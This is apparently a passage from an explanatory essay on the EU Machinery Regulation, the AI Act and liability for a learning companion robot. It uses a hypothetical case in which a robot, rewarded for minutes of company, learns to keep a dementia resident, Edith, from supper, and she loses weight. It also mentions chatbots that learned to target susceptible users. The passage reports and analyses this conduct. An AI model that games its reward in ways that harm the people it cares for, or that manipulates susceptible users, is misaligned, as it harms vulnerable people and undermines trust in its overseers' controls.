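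A companion robot also has to count as machinery. The definition covers a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, that has a drive system and is assembled for a specific application. This fits a robot that rolls across the room or moves its flippers. But the regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use, audio and video equipment, and information technology equipment if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already apply to them. The exclusion does not mention companion robots, so manufacturers of home models may argue that it covers their products. The argument that a robot is a household appliance is weaker if it was designed for care homes.

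The regulation's rules on "substantial modification" are unlikely to cover a learned habit. The term means a change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes certain new protective measures necessary, such as guards or extra stability. Edith's robot does not need a guard or a wider base. The manufacturer could also say it had planned for the robot to learn.

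Under the July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as human oversight, logs and monitoring after sale. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, and some manufacturers will eventually have to provide several of the checks in the table as a result.

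But the new requirements will cover only high-risk AI that is a safety component or is itself a product under the regulation. Under the amendment's preamble, AI intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience does not fulfil a safety function. Choosing songs for Edith would normally fall into that group. Regulators in both Europe and America might therefore examine a robot that could knock her over or that claimed to treat her dementia, but not one that kept her from supper.

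### Who is responsible for what the robot learned

Suppose Edith has lost four kilograms by June, and her daughter asks who is responsible. The robot learned the sing-along from Edith's reactions, a carer approved it, and nobody programmed the robot to keep her from supper.

Some writers hold users responsible because they supervise the robot and it learns from them. Kubota and colleagues call such views antiquated. They cite Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame someone who had little control over what an autonomous machine did. Other writers see a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is clearly at fault because nobody could have predicted what the robot would do. Some would hold the robot itself responsible, but critics object that responsibility means nothing to a machine that cannot understand the consequences of its actions.

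Edith is not to blame. She sang because she liked the songs, and she did not know that her singing was training a machine. The carer had more control, but the request left out the one fact she needed. The carer would share the responsibility if she had known about supper and approved the change because it made the dining room quieter.

The responsibility gap also looks smaller if one asks who could have prevented the harm. The manufacturer could not have predicted this habit, but it chose to reward the robot for minutes of company. Experiments on chatbots had already shown that training on approval can teach a model to target susceptible users. The manufacturer also controlled the limits, the tests and the wording of the request. The care home decided when the robot was on, whether its software could read the meal records and whether anyone had time to read the log. Kubota and colleagues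 note a growing emphasis on "responsible robotics", which places responsibility on researchers and developers and requires organisations to assign people to resolve ethical problems. For Edith's robot, that would mean a named person at the manufacturer and, ideally, another at the home.

An insurer could not control the robot directly, but it could refuse to cover a home that had no log or no way to restore an earlier version of the robot. It could also charge manufacturers more if their robots learned without limits. An insurer that handled claims from many homes might notice patterns that people in any one home could not. One risk is that insurers would demand constant recording of residents, or treat a carer's approval as proof that the carer was at fault.

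People with personal or professional experience of dementia have also raised the question of liability. In *Designing user-centered policy for social robotics*, Dosso, Martin and colleagues (2025) analysed 47 policy documents on social robots and then interviewed 17 people in Canada: two with experience of living with dementia, nine care partners and six professionals. Liability came up in 40% of the documents and seven of the interviews. One care partner wanted legal rules under which a robot's manufacturer "can be held accountable" for what the robot does. Participants mostly wanted governments and the healthcare sector to take responsibility for policy. One objected to involving industry because companies would put profits first.

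This is limited evidence of what people with dementia want. Dosso and colleagues excluded anyone with advanced cognitive impairment, so nobody in Edith's later situation could take part. They also gave participants a summary of the main themes in the policies, which may have prompted some to mention liability. The documents date from 2010 to April 2021, so they predate the Machinery Regulation and the FDA's guidance on change control plans.

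One care partner wanted policymakers to involve patients from the start, instead of bringing them in later "to rubber stamp things". A care home could do the same before its robots arrive by asking residents and their families which parts of the day, such as supper, a robot must never interrupt.
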